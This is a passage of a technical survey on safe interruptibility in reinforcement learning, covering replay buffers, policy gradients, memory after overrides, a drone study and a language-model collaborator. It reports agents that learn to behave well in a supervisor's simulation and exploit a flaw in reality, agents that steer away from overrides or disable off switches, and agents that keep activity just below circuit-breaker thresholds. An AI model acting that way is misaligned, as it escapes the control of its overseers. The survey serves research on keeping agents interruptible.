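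Other methods try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most. Langlois and Everitt tested one of these, an evolution strategy, in a task where a supervisor simulates the agent before letting it act. The agent can complete a real task for a reward of 2 or exploit a flaw for 3. If it exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor makes it abort the real task, which earns −3. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable despite its lower reward, because the supervisor can see from its behaviour that the rewards are wrong.

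### An adversary who distorts what the agent sees

All these repairs assume that the agent knows which state it is in. Åslund and colleagues (2018) drop this assumption and find a trade-off between following the best policy and escaping a danger that an adversary has created.

One example has three states, x, y and z, and an operator can interrupt the agent only in y. The best plan is to alternate between y and z, taking action a in y and action b in z, which earns 16.1 per round trip. Going through x instead earns 15.1. Taking action a in z loses 30 and keeps the agent in z. If an adversary makes z look like y, an agent that always follows the best policy takes action a in z forever, where nobody can interrupt it.

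An agent that sometimes acts at random will eventually take action b and return to y. If it takes b on 1 per cent of steps, it escapes after 100 steps on average. But it also makes mistakes in z that reduce its reward when there is no adversary. Ignoring discounting, the route through x becomes better once the agent takes the wrong action more than about once in 30 steps. Åslund and colleagues observe that earlier work on interruptibility implicitly set the probability of escape to zero, because it required agents to eventually follow the best policy.

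The random actions must also be hard to predict. If the agent chose only between its two preferred actions, the adversary could prepare for both. Åslund and colleagues therefore recommend spreading the random choices widely while avoiding actions known to be unsafe. Their convergence theorem applies only until the adversary interferes, so it doesn't describe what an agent learns during an attack.

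The paper covers one learner, one operator and one adversary, and leaves larger numbers of each to future work. With several learners, distorted perception could also undermine pruning. Suppose agents cannot tell y from z, spend half their time in each, and take action a, which earns 0.1 in y and −30 in z. Their average reward is about −15. If an operator interrupts 90 per cent of the steps in y and the agents discard them, the average over the remaining steps falls to about −27. The interruptions depend only on the true state, as the theorem requires, but the remaining steps are a biased sample because the agents cannot see that state.

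## Neural networks, stored experience and policy-gradient learners

An agent that cannot tell two states apart averages their values, and interruptions can distort that average. A neural network can cause the same problem even if the agents see the state perfectly, because it uses the same parameters to estimate the values of many states. The theorems of El Mhamdi and colleagues cover only lookup tables, which have a separate entry for each pair of state and action.

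### One update changes many values

In proving Theorem 2, El Mhamdi and colleagues first show that the new value of one table entry does not depend on θ. They then extend this to the whole table, since a step changes no other entry. In a neural network, however, each update changes parameters that states share, so the values of other states change too.

The smallest example has a single parameter, w, which serves as the estimate for two states. The correct value is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and each visit moves w a tenth of the way towards the correct value for that state. If the agent visits both equally often, w settles around 0.5. If interruptions send it to the second state on 90 per cent of steps, w settles around

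0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Every target was correct, and a table would have learned 0 and 1 in both cases. If another action in the first state gave a reward of 0.6, the agent would take it with w at 0.5, but at 0.9 it would prefer an action that gives no reward.

This learner technically meets the second condition of dynamic safe interruptibility. From w = 0.5, a visit to the first state gives 0.45 and a visit to the second gives 0.55, whatever θ is. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that their definition suits function approximators, such as networks, because it does not require convergence to an optimum. The definition does apply to function approximators, but it guarantees less for them than for tables. In a table, the average update in each state is zero at a fixed point, so the number of visits does not matter. Here, no value of w makes the average update zero in both states. Instead, w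 settles where the updates from the two states cancel out, and interruptions move that point by changing how often each state is visited.

A larger network could give the two states different values. If it could fit every state exactly, the number of visits would affect only how fast it learned. Practical networks probably fall in between. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) trained some agents only on fresh experience, and these agents performed poorly. The researchers explain that random moves took the agents into states they had not visited for a long time, where updates for other states had distorted the Q-values.

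Networks also weaken the case for Q-learning, which is safe under interruption because it learns off-policy. Off-policy learning can become unstable when combined with function approximation and bootstrapping (using the learner's own estimates as part of its targets). *Convergent Tree Backup and Retrace with Function Approximation* (2017) calls this combination a "deadly triad".

### Replaying experience from long after an interruption

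Deep Q-learning usually stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. El Mhamdi and colleagues think networks may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggest replaying a step more often if the agents had not been interrupted for a long time. They think this would probably solve the problem, but they did not test it.

Unlike pruning, the proposal addresses which states the agents visit. It should work if operators intervene at random times and the effects wear off. In the one-parameter example, steps from long after an interruption would again be split equally between the two states, and w would return to about 0.5.

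The proposal can produce the error it was meant to prevent if interruptions depend on the state. Suppose the agent visits both states equally often whatever it does, and an operator always calls for an interruption in the first state, with θ = 0.9. An ordinary buffer would hold the two states in the right proportion, and w would be 0.5. But if the agent replays only steps that end a long uninterrupted stretch, it keeps a tenth as many steps from the first state as from the second. The first state's share falls to 0.1/1.1, or 9 per cent, and w rises to 0.91.

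In this example, the agent could avoid the error by ignoring the current step when it checks for recent interruptions. In most environments, however, a long stretch without interruptions is a sign that the agent has stayed away from places where people intervene. Such stretches can also be rare. If operators interrupt a random 10 per cent of steps, 12 per cent of steps follow at least 20 uninterrupted ones. If they interrupt 90 per cent, only one step in 1,000 follows at least three uninterrupted ones.

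### Old partners in the buffer

With several learners, a buffer mixes experience from periods when the partners had different policies and θ had different values. Suppose b prefers 0 and explores with ε = 0.2, while an operator tries to make it play 1 at every step. If θ rose steadily from 0 to 0.9 while the buffer filled, b played 1 on about 50 per cent of the stored steps. It now plays 1 on 91 per cent of steps, and without interruptions it would play 1 on 10 per cent. An independent learner that trains on the whole buffer learns a value that matches neither b's current behaviour nor its behaviour without interruptions.

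A tabular joint-action learner does not have this problem, because the outcome of a joint action does not depend on the age of the stored experience or on θ.

Pruning does not fully protect independent learners that use a buffer. If two agents can each be interrupted at every step and θ is 0.9, pruning keeps 1 per cent of steps. A buffer of 10,000 steps, the size Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow, would then span a million steps of play. Suppose that 100,000 steps ago, b switched from preferring action 0 to preferring action 1. Without interruptions, the whole buffer would come from after the switch and would show b playing 1 on 90 per cent of steps. With pruning, nine-tenths of the buffer predates the switch, and b plays 1 on only 18 per cent of the stored steps. Although no stored step contains an interruption, θ still affects what a learns because it determines how old the data are. Designers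 could limit the buffer by age instead of size, but if it held only steps from the last 10,000, a would have about 100 to learn from.

### Correcting for partners that change

Early work avoided stale data by using small buffers or none. Foerster and colleagues instead tried two corrections in the video game StarCraft. A team of three or five soldiers, each controlled by its own agent with a partial view of the map, fought a team of the same size run by the game.

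The first correction stores the probability of the partners' actions at the time of collection. When an agent replays the step, it weights the error by

(probability of those actions now) / (probability of those actions then)

With full observation, this makes old experience count as if the present partners had produced it. With partial observation, it is only approximate.

Whether it helps with interruptions depends on what "now" means. If the numerator describes the partners' actual behavior, it includes the interruptions, and the agent adapts to them more accurately. If it describes the partners' own policies, and the denominator includes the interruptions, the weights remove the effect of the interruptions on average. The table applies this second version to b from the example above, with all data collected at the same θ. It shows the value a learns for playing 0, which should be 0.9.

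| θ | No weights | Exact weights | Weights capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The last column matters because Foerster and colleagues capped their weights at 2 to reduce variance. At θ = 0.9, the rare steps on which agent b plays 0 need a weight of 10. With the cap, agent a wrongly switches to playing 1 once θ passes about 0.94.

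Even exact weights fail the second condition, because the distribution of updates still depends on θ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.5, a match raises the estimate to 0.55 if θ is 0, but to 1 if θ is 0.9. The average update is the same in both cases, so the fixed points do not move.

The second correction gives each agent a "fingerprint" of two extra inputs, the number of training iterations and the exploration rate, which indicate how far training has progressed. The network can then learn different values for different stages. For networks without memory, the fingerprint worked much better than the weights. Combining the two gave no further benefit.

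Designers could add θ to the fingerprint and evaluate the trained network at θ = 0, but the network would have to separate the effect of θ from that of ε. Under Orseau and Armstrong's schedule with both constants equal to 1, θ is always 1 − ε, so the training data never include a partner that explores little and is also rarely interrupted. An input showing whether each partner was interrupted on that step would be more useful, because the agent could learn from every step and then compute values with that input set to no interruptions. For a table, this amounts to keeping separate entries for interrupted and uninterrupted steps, and the uninterrupted entries would be the same as under pruning.

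Later methods mostly continue the effort to keep up with partners:

- *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2018) describes a deep learner that applies leniency to replayed steps. If its leniency fades as θ rises, it has the same timing problem as the lenient learners discussed earlier.
- *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a buffer from which all agents replay the same period of an episode together. This makes their data consistent, but the interruptions remain in it.
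- *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) models an environment whose rules change at certain times, and the agent's aim is to earn as much as possible throughout. An agent that succeeds at this adapts to interruptions too.
- *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns detecting such changes during learning. A detector could serve as a substitute for the interruption signal, but only if it could tell an override from a partner that has learned something new.

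None of these methods is designed to meet the second condition. Replay has no direct effect on the first, because replaying a joint action does not count as trying it again.

### Policy gradients

Many current systems learn a policy directly instead of deriving one from Q-values. A policy-gradient learner makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, is on-policy because its formula assumes the agent chose the recorded actions.

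An interruption breaks this assumption even in a task with one state. Suppose action 1 earns 1, action 0 earns 0.6, and the agent currently chooses each half the time. Under the standard formula, each use of action 1 pushes the policy towards it by 0.5 times the reward, and each use of action 0 pushes the other way by the same rule. The average push towards action 1 is

0.5 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.10

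If an operator forces action 0 with θ = 0.5, the agent takes action 1 on only a quarter of steps, and the average push becomes

0.25 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.10

The agent learns to prefer the action the operator forces on it. A Q-learner would have learned the correct values, 1 and 0.6, from the same record.

Subtracting the average reward from each reward, as most implementations do, makes the updates go in the right direction again here. With more actions, it may only slow the shift toward the forced action. If three equally likely actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0, and the operator forces the second half the time, the second initially gains probability more than twice as fast as the first. Skipping the interrupted steps works better in this one-state task, because the agent chose all the remaining actions itself. In longer tasks, skipping steps would leave gaps that distort any reward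 total spanning them.

These learners were an open problem from the start because Orseau and Armstrong's proofs did not cover them. Leike and colleagues wrote that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible, although a simple change can sometimes make on-policy methods safely interruptible. A conference reviewer of El Mhamdi and colleagues' paper thought the lack of on-policy analysis seemed a major omission, and asked whether strong entropy regularization, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random, might help. Such regularization could help with the first condition by maintaining exploration, but it would not correct the push in the example.

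Soft actor-critic is a more promising candidate, since it uses entropy regularization but also learns Q-values. As *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) explains, its one-step target can use experience from any policy, because the current policy is used only to choose the next action. Safe Sarsa uses the same idea. The guarantee no longer holds if the target adds up rewards over several steps, since those rewards depend on the actions the agent actually took. For the warehouse robot, a two-step target for going outside would average 1 − θ/2, the same value that Sarsa learns. Leike and colleagues saw this effect in their whisky task, where Rainbow with three-step targets quickly learned to avoid the whisky, behaving partly like an on-policy learner. They therefore used one-step targets.

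### Shared critics

Teams of agents often train their policies with a shared critic, a network that estimates the value of their joint actions. In MADDPG, the buffer holds every agent's action and reward, according to *A Survey on DRL based UAV Communications and Networking* (2025). The critic is then a joint-action learner, and the requirement to observe all actions is easy to meet if training takes place on one computer. Designers could log interruptions in the buffer too.

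Theorem 2 would extend to a critic that stored its values in a table, provided that its one-step targets drew the next actions from the agents' own policies. But agents can still learn the wrong policies from a correct critic. In the earlier game, matching on 0 gives a reward of 2, matching on 1 gives 1, and an operator makes b play 1 although it prefers 0. If a's policy update takes b's actions from the buffer at θ = 0.9, playing 0 scores 0.18 and playing 1 scores 0.91, the same as for an independent learner, so a learns to play 1. If the update draws b's actions from b's own policy, the scores are 1.8 and 0.1, and a learns to play 0.

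Some critics also lose the protection that comes from observing joint actions because, to save space, they build the team's value from a separate term for each agent, as in *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients* (2020). The simplest version adds one term for a to one for b. If this sum is fitted to the original matching game while a plays at random and interruptions make b play 1 on 90 per cent of steps, the best fit values a's playing 1 at 0.9 and playing 0 at 0.1, whatever b does. An independent learner would have found the same values. The sum cannot represent how a's best action depends on b's, so it averages over b's behaviour.

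Critics that learn from several steps at once need a correction for interrupted actions. *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients* points out that the variance of importance weights grows exponentially with the number of agents. With b's policy and θ = 0.9, the variance is about 8 for one interrupted agent and about 59,000 for five.

The paper uses tree backup instead, which gives later steps less influence if the agents' own policies would have been unlikely to take the recorded actions. Tree backup does not need θ. In the tabular case, interruptions do not change its fixed points, but they do change the distribution of a single update. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) replaces tree backup with Retrace, which uses importance weights capped at 1. Under interruption, this works only if the logged probability of each action accounts for the override. If b's own policy plays 1 with probability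 0.1 and the log also records 0.1 when b is forced to play 1, the weight is 1 and the critic's update weights the move as if b had chosen it.

### What modified-action decision processes show

Langlois and Everitt give the most general account of which algorithms ignore overrides. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the usual model. The function gives the probability that each action is actually taken, given the state and the agent's whole policy. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions are a special case of this model.

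Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on the equation its values satisfy when learning ends, not on whether it is off-policy or on-policy. Safe Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy but ignores overrides just as off-policy Q-learning does.

| Algorithm | Adapts to overrides of the current action | Adapts to later overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | no |
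| Safe Sarsa | no | no |
| Sarsa | no | yes |
| Evolution strategy | yes | yes |

An agent that adapts to later overrides may steer towards states where overrides are less likely, for example by disabling an off switch. An agent that adapts to overrides of its current action may also change its policy to avoid triggering them.

Sarsa may have no stable solution. In one example, action 1 earns 2 and ends the task, action 2 loses 2 and ends it, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. An override replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the agent is certain to choose 3. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always chooses action 1 values action 3 at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is more than 2, so it should switch to action 3. Once it always chooses action 3, the override lowers that action's value to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so it should switch back to action 1.

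REINFORCE does not fit the table. Langlois and Everitt tested it on a choice between three actions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and an override that favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning put all its probability on the best action and earned −0.46 on average, because it ignored the override. The evolution strategy exploited the override and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost equally between the first two actions and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

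All these results concern one agent. When several agents learn independently, overriding one changes the environment of the others, and the theorem that Q-learning is unaffected by overrides does not cover this case.

The safe interruptibility theorem for a single Q-learner extends to several agents if they all receive the same reward and each learns a table of values for joint actions, updating it with the maximum over all joint actions. Each agent then does the same calculations as a single Q-learner whose action is the joint action. The theorem holds even for overrides that depend on every agent's policy, as long as every joint action keeps recurring. There is no comparable proof for independent learners, multi-agent policy gradients or neural networks.

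### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to measure dynamic safe interruptibility. The tests by Leike and colleagues and by Langlois and Everitt each involve a single learner, and Foerster and colleagues did not interrupt their agents.

An informal test by Möhn shows that such measurements can easily mislead. Möhn trained Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning to balance a pole on a moving cart, and ended the episode whenever the cart went more than 1 unit to the right. Interruptions shifted the cart's average position to the left by 0.06 under Sarsa(λ) and by 0.09 under Q-learning. Möhn drew no firm conclusion and listed many unexplained features of the data, so the larger shift may not mean that interruptions affected Q-learning more. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem also did not apply, because the interruptions ended episodes instead of overriding actions.

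An earlier version had a more basic flaw, which Möhn, posting as rmoehn on the forum LessWrong, credits Armstrong with spotting. It counted how long the cart spent on each side of the boundary. An uninterrupted cart could cross, come back and add more time to the count, but an interrupted one could not, so even a learner that ignored interruptions would have seemed to avoid them.

A test of the second condition could avoid this by examining single updates. Researchers would freeze two agents and their buffers partway through training, then fix the state and the first agent's action. They would let the second agent act under different values of θ and record the first agent's next Q-values. In the matching game from Theorem 3, the estimate should rise with probability 0.10 at θ = 0 and 0.05 at θ = 0.5. About 430 trials at each setting would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference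 at the 5 per cent significance level. Independent learners should fail this test, while joint-action learners and learners that prune should pass.

For networks, the test would also have to track the agents over the long run, because the learner with one parameter passes the one-step test and still ends up with the wrong value. Researchers could train many pairs of simulated cars, some with Adam braking and some without, then stop the braking and the learning and measure how closely the second car follows. They would need to report every run. Leike and colleagues discarded the worst quarter of their runs because A2C was unstable, but in a safety test, the worst runs might be the ones in which interruptions did the most harm.

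## Agents that remember being interrupted: a drone and a language-model collaborator

El Mhamdi and colleagues assume agents that see the full state at every step and so need no memory. These agents choose each action from the current state and their Q-values alone. Many real agents see only part of their surroundings and have to remember the rest. Pruning protects them less well, because an agent can leave an interrupted step out of its training data and still carry its effects in memory.

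Take a robot in a dark corridor with a door at cell 6. The robot knows where it is only by counting its moves. It earns 1 for turning into the doorway and 0 for turning into the wall. In half of the runs, an operator tries to push it back one cell when the count reaches 5, and the robot obeys with probability θ. Suppose the robot drops the interrupted step from its count as well as from its training data. The count then stays at 5 although the robot is in cell 4, so after two more moves it is at the door with a count of 7. It has already turned by then, at a count of 6, and hit the wall. Nobody interrupted that turn, so a pruning agent learns from it. On average, turning at a count of 6 now earns

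1 − 0.5θ

which is 0.55 at θ = 0.9. The pruning theorem does not cover this case, because it compares steps taken in the same true state, while the robot stores its values by count.

A better robot would count the interrupted move but not learn from it. Its count would drop to 4, it would still find the door, and the value of turning at 6 would stay at 1 for every θ. The interruption would affect what the robot did next, as it should, because the robot is in a different place. But a neural network has no explicit count to correct. It has to learn how to update its memory, and an override can leave that memory in a state the network handles badly.

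### A drone after an override

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, by Conrad, Panda and colleagues at Cranfield University, studies this problem with a simulated drone. The drone crosses a square 20 metres wide at constant speed, steering only by turning, while ten other aircraft wander more slowly. The drone can track at most three of them at once, and its readings are often out of date or missing. It repeatedly sees its destination for half a second, then loses sight of it for four seconds.

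The task requires memory. A network without memory succeeded on only about 10 per cent of flights with three other aircraft. A network with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries numbers from one step to the next, kept passing a 75 per cent threshold as the researchers raised the number of aircraft to ten.

In the main tests, a supervisor takes over the steering for one or two seconds, and the drone always obeys. Three of the five supervisors try to keep the drone safe. The fourth is hostile and steers away from the destination and towards the nearest aircraft. The fifth, which never appeared in training, flies straight ahead, as a drone might after losing its radio link.

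During an override, the network keeps proposing actions and updating its memory. Afterwards, the training algorithm, a policy-gradient method called PPO, gives the network no credit or blame for the actions it proposed on the interrupted steps. This pruning is only partial, because the interrupted steps still train the critic and the credit for an action just before an override still includes rewards received during it. The overrides in training came at random times, so the drone had little opportunity to learn to avoid them. It could have learned to do so if particular manoeuvres had triggered them.

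Conrad and colleagues simulated each scenario with and without an override, using the same starting conditions and random seed. They excluded pairs of runs with a collision during the override or in the next 1.5 seconds, to avoid attributing a supervisor's mistakes to the network. They also fitted linear formulas that estimate facts such as the drone's position from the contents of its memory. These formulas became less accurate after an override, especially for past events, because new observations could not restore that information.

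Interrupted flights that lost more memory were more likely to fail when their uninterrupted twins succeeded. This happened in 54 per cent of pairs in the quarter with the greatest memory loss, compared with 39 per cent in the quarter with the least. An override also moves the drone, which could explain some of the failures, so the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into its uninterrupted twin without moving the drone. This alone raised the collision rate by 4.6 per cent.

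The disruption also tends to sustain itself. When both networks received the same observations after an override, the difference between their memories shrank quickly. In actual flights it shrank much more slowly, probably because the altered memory changed the steering, which changed what the drone saw and then what it remembered. Long overrides did more harm than several short ones. A single two-second override turned success into failure in 48 per cent of pairs, compared with about 30 per cent for four half-second overrides.

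Wiping the memory at the end of an override also removed useful information, which made collisions more common. Pruning doesn't cause this problem for a learner with a table, because the table holds nothing about the current flight.

### Telling the drone about the override

Conrad and colleagues instead gave the network two extra inputs: the action it last proposed, and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced that action. They tried three ways of using this information:

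- The dual-feature network processes flight data and interruption data separately, then puts both into one memory.
- The dual-memory network keeps a separate memory for each and combines them only when it chooses an action.
- The gated network uses the interruption data to amplify, weaken or shift the flight data before they enter memory.

After an override, the standard network collided in 15 per cent of pairs, compared with 4 to 6 per cent for the new designs. It had trained with the same overrides, so that training does not explain the improvement. The best design reduced these collisions by 74 per cent and reduced mission failures caused by interruptions by 69 per cent, and flights without overrides went as well as before. When a human operator interrupted 40 flights with each network, the rate of failures caused by interruptions was about 65 per cent for the standard network and 21 to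 25 per cent for the new designs. However, the dual-memory network did little better than the standard one when a supervisor took over every time another aircraft came within two metres.

This is the opposite of Orseau and Armstrong's approach, which makes interruptions look like the agent's own choices. They were concerned with what an agent learns over all of training, whereas Conrad and colleagues want their agent to fly safely in the seconds after it regains control. Knowing which actions were not its own helps the agent do that.

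El Mhamdi and colleagues' suggestion that every quantity a policy depends on should meet their second condition would apply to memory too. Taken literally, it would favour the wrong network. The standard network's memory changes only with what the drone observes, which doesn't depend on θ once we know the state and the action carried out. The new designs also store the flag. Suppose the drone would turn left 10 per cent of the time by itself, and a supervisor always tries to make it turn left. If we know that it turned left, the probability that the flag is on is

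θ / (θ + 0.1 (1 − θ))

This value is 0 without interruptions and 0.91 at θ = 0.5. The memory's contents therefore depend on θ, so the safer network fails the condition. A more sensible extension would apply the condition to what training changes permanently and exempt what the agent remembers within one flight.

Only one aircraft learns in this study. The other ten change course at random, so they cannot learn to exploit the drone's overrides as Bob's car exploited Adam's. Conrad and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work.

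### A collaborator that weighs what it hears

Language models that work in groups remember interruptions in a more obvious way, because the conversation so far is part of their input. In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to play the members of a group solving a puzzle. A second model, GPT-4o, which did not learn, intervened on every turn with a question or suggestion.

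In one puzzle, the group must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. If the cards show U, S, 8 and 9, the right answer is U and 9. People often choose 8, which cannot disprove the rule whatever is on its back. In the other puzzle, the group works out the weights of coloured blocks with a balance scale.

Nath and Krishnaswamy wanted a collaborator that would use good suggestions and resist misleading ones. They added a penalty to ordinary PPO training, which maximizes

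task reward − λ_H D(π ‖ π_ref) − λ D(π ‖ π_CF)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first penalty keeps the model's policy π close to that of a reference model trained to imitate GPT-4o. The second penalty, which is new, compares how likely the model's reply is with how likely it would be if the prompt also stated that the intervener's suggestion will definitely not improve performance.

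For example, suppose the model chooses card 9 with probability 0.9, but the added statement would lower this to 0.5. The divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

With λ = 0.2, the penalty is about 0.07. If the right choice earns a reward of 1, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4 to the expected reward, so the change is still worthwhile. With λ = 1, the penalty would cancel nearly all of that gain. In Nath and Krishnaswamy's tests on the card puzzle, 0.2 worked best. A value of 1 favored consistency over solving the task, and 0.01 made the model worse at distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones.

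Both prompts contain the suggestion and differ only in the added statement, so the penalty does not directly measure how much the suggestion influences the model. A model that followed every suggestion under both prompts would incur no penalty. The model therefore has to learn from the task reward which suggestions to reject.

The table gives the results for 100 conversations per puzzle, each 15 turns long. The block score combines the accuracy of the group's conclusions with how many of the 37 possible conclusions its members agree on. DPO and IPO train a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

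| Training method | Block score | Card accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 5.97 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary PPO | 7.37 | 0.81 |
| IPO | 7.64 | 0.78 |
| Prompt stating that suggestions always help | 8.09 | 0.76 |
| DPO | 9.56 | 0.82 |
| PPO with the new penalty | 14.06 | 0.88 |

The new method also scored highest when the agents could exchange only structured statements instead of free text, with a block score of 10.87, compared with 7.81 for the next best method.

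The trained model clearly uses the interventions. In a smaller test of 50 conversations per puzzle, it had a block score of only 7.23 and a card accuracy of 0.75 when the interventions were hidden from it. There is less evidence that it resists misleading ones. GPT-4o's suggestions were meant to help, and Nath and Krishnaswamy report no separate score for bad ones. In one of their examples, a suggestion to check an irrelevant consonant leaves the group with a worse answer. In another, several members ignore a correct hint about odd numbers.

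### Two meanings of "safely interruptible"

Nath and Krishnaswamy call their collaborator "safely interruptible" and cite Orseau and Armstrong, but use the term differently. In Orseau and Armstrong's work, an interruption overrides the agent's action, and the agent should not learn from it. Nath and Krishnaswamy treat an interruption as a remark that the agent may accept or reject, and the agent should revise its view if the remark is good.

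An agent cannot both exclude an intervention from its training data and treat it as a suggestion to consider. If the collaborator pruned every turn that contained an intervention, it would have no training data left. If it treated an order to stop as a suggestion, it might consider the order and carry on. Nath and Krishnaswamy write that a robust collaborator "knows when to stop listening", which is useful in a card puzzle but would be dangerous in a car that Adam is trying to stop.

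Designers could reduce the conflict by separating commands from advice. Adam's car could obey the brake, and he could also send a message that the road is icy. Bob's car would leave the braking out of its training but learn from the message. It would then need some of the judgment that Nath and Krishnaswamy try to teach, since a hostile Adam could send false messages. But braking is also evidence about the road, and if Adam sent no message, Bob's car would learn nothing from his braking at the same icy bend every winter.

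### Stopping a network of agents

In larger networks, it is less clear what an interruption should stop. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that general AI may first emerge from many specialised agents that delegate tasks to one another, and propose safety rules for markets in which such agents trade. Authorised overseers should be able to stop a single action, a whole agent, or work that the agent has passed on to others. Stopping delegated work requires a reliable record of every delegated task. If an interruption proves unwarranted, the agents also need a safe way to resume. The drone study suggests that resuming safely may be difficult for agents with memory.

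Automatic "circuit breakers" slow or halt trading when activity crosses a threshold, and Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to adapt by keeping their activity just below it. They propose varying the thresholds and keeping them secret. This makes the interruptions harder to predict, but agents can still learn from them. Tomašev and colleagues do not discuss what the remaining agents learn when an overseer stops one agent.

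Keeping the threshold secret is also hard to combine with pruning, which requires every agent to know when an interruption has occurred. A market could announce each halt without revealing the threshold, but an agent that did not prune could use the announcements to estimate it. Even if every agent pruned as required, a bias could remain, because these circuit breakers respond to the agents' actions.
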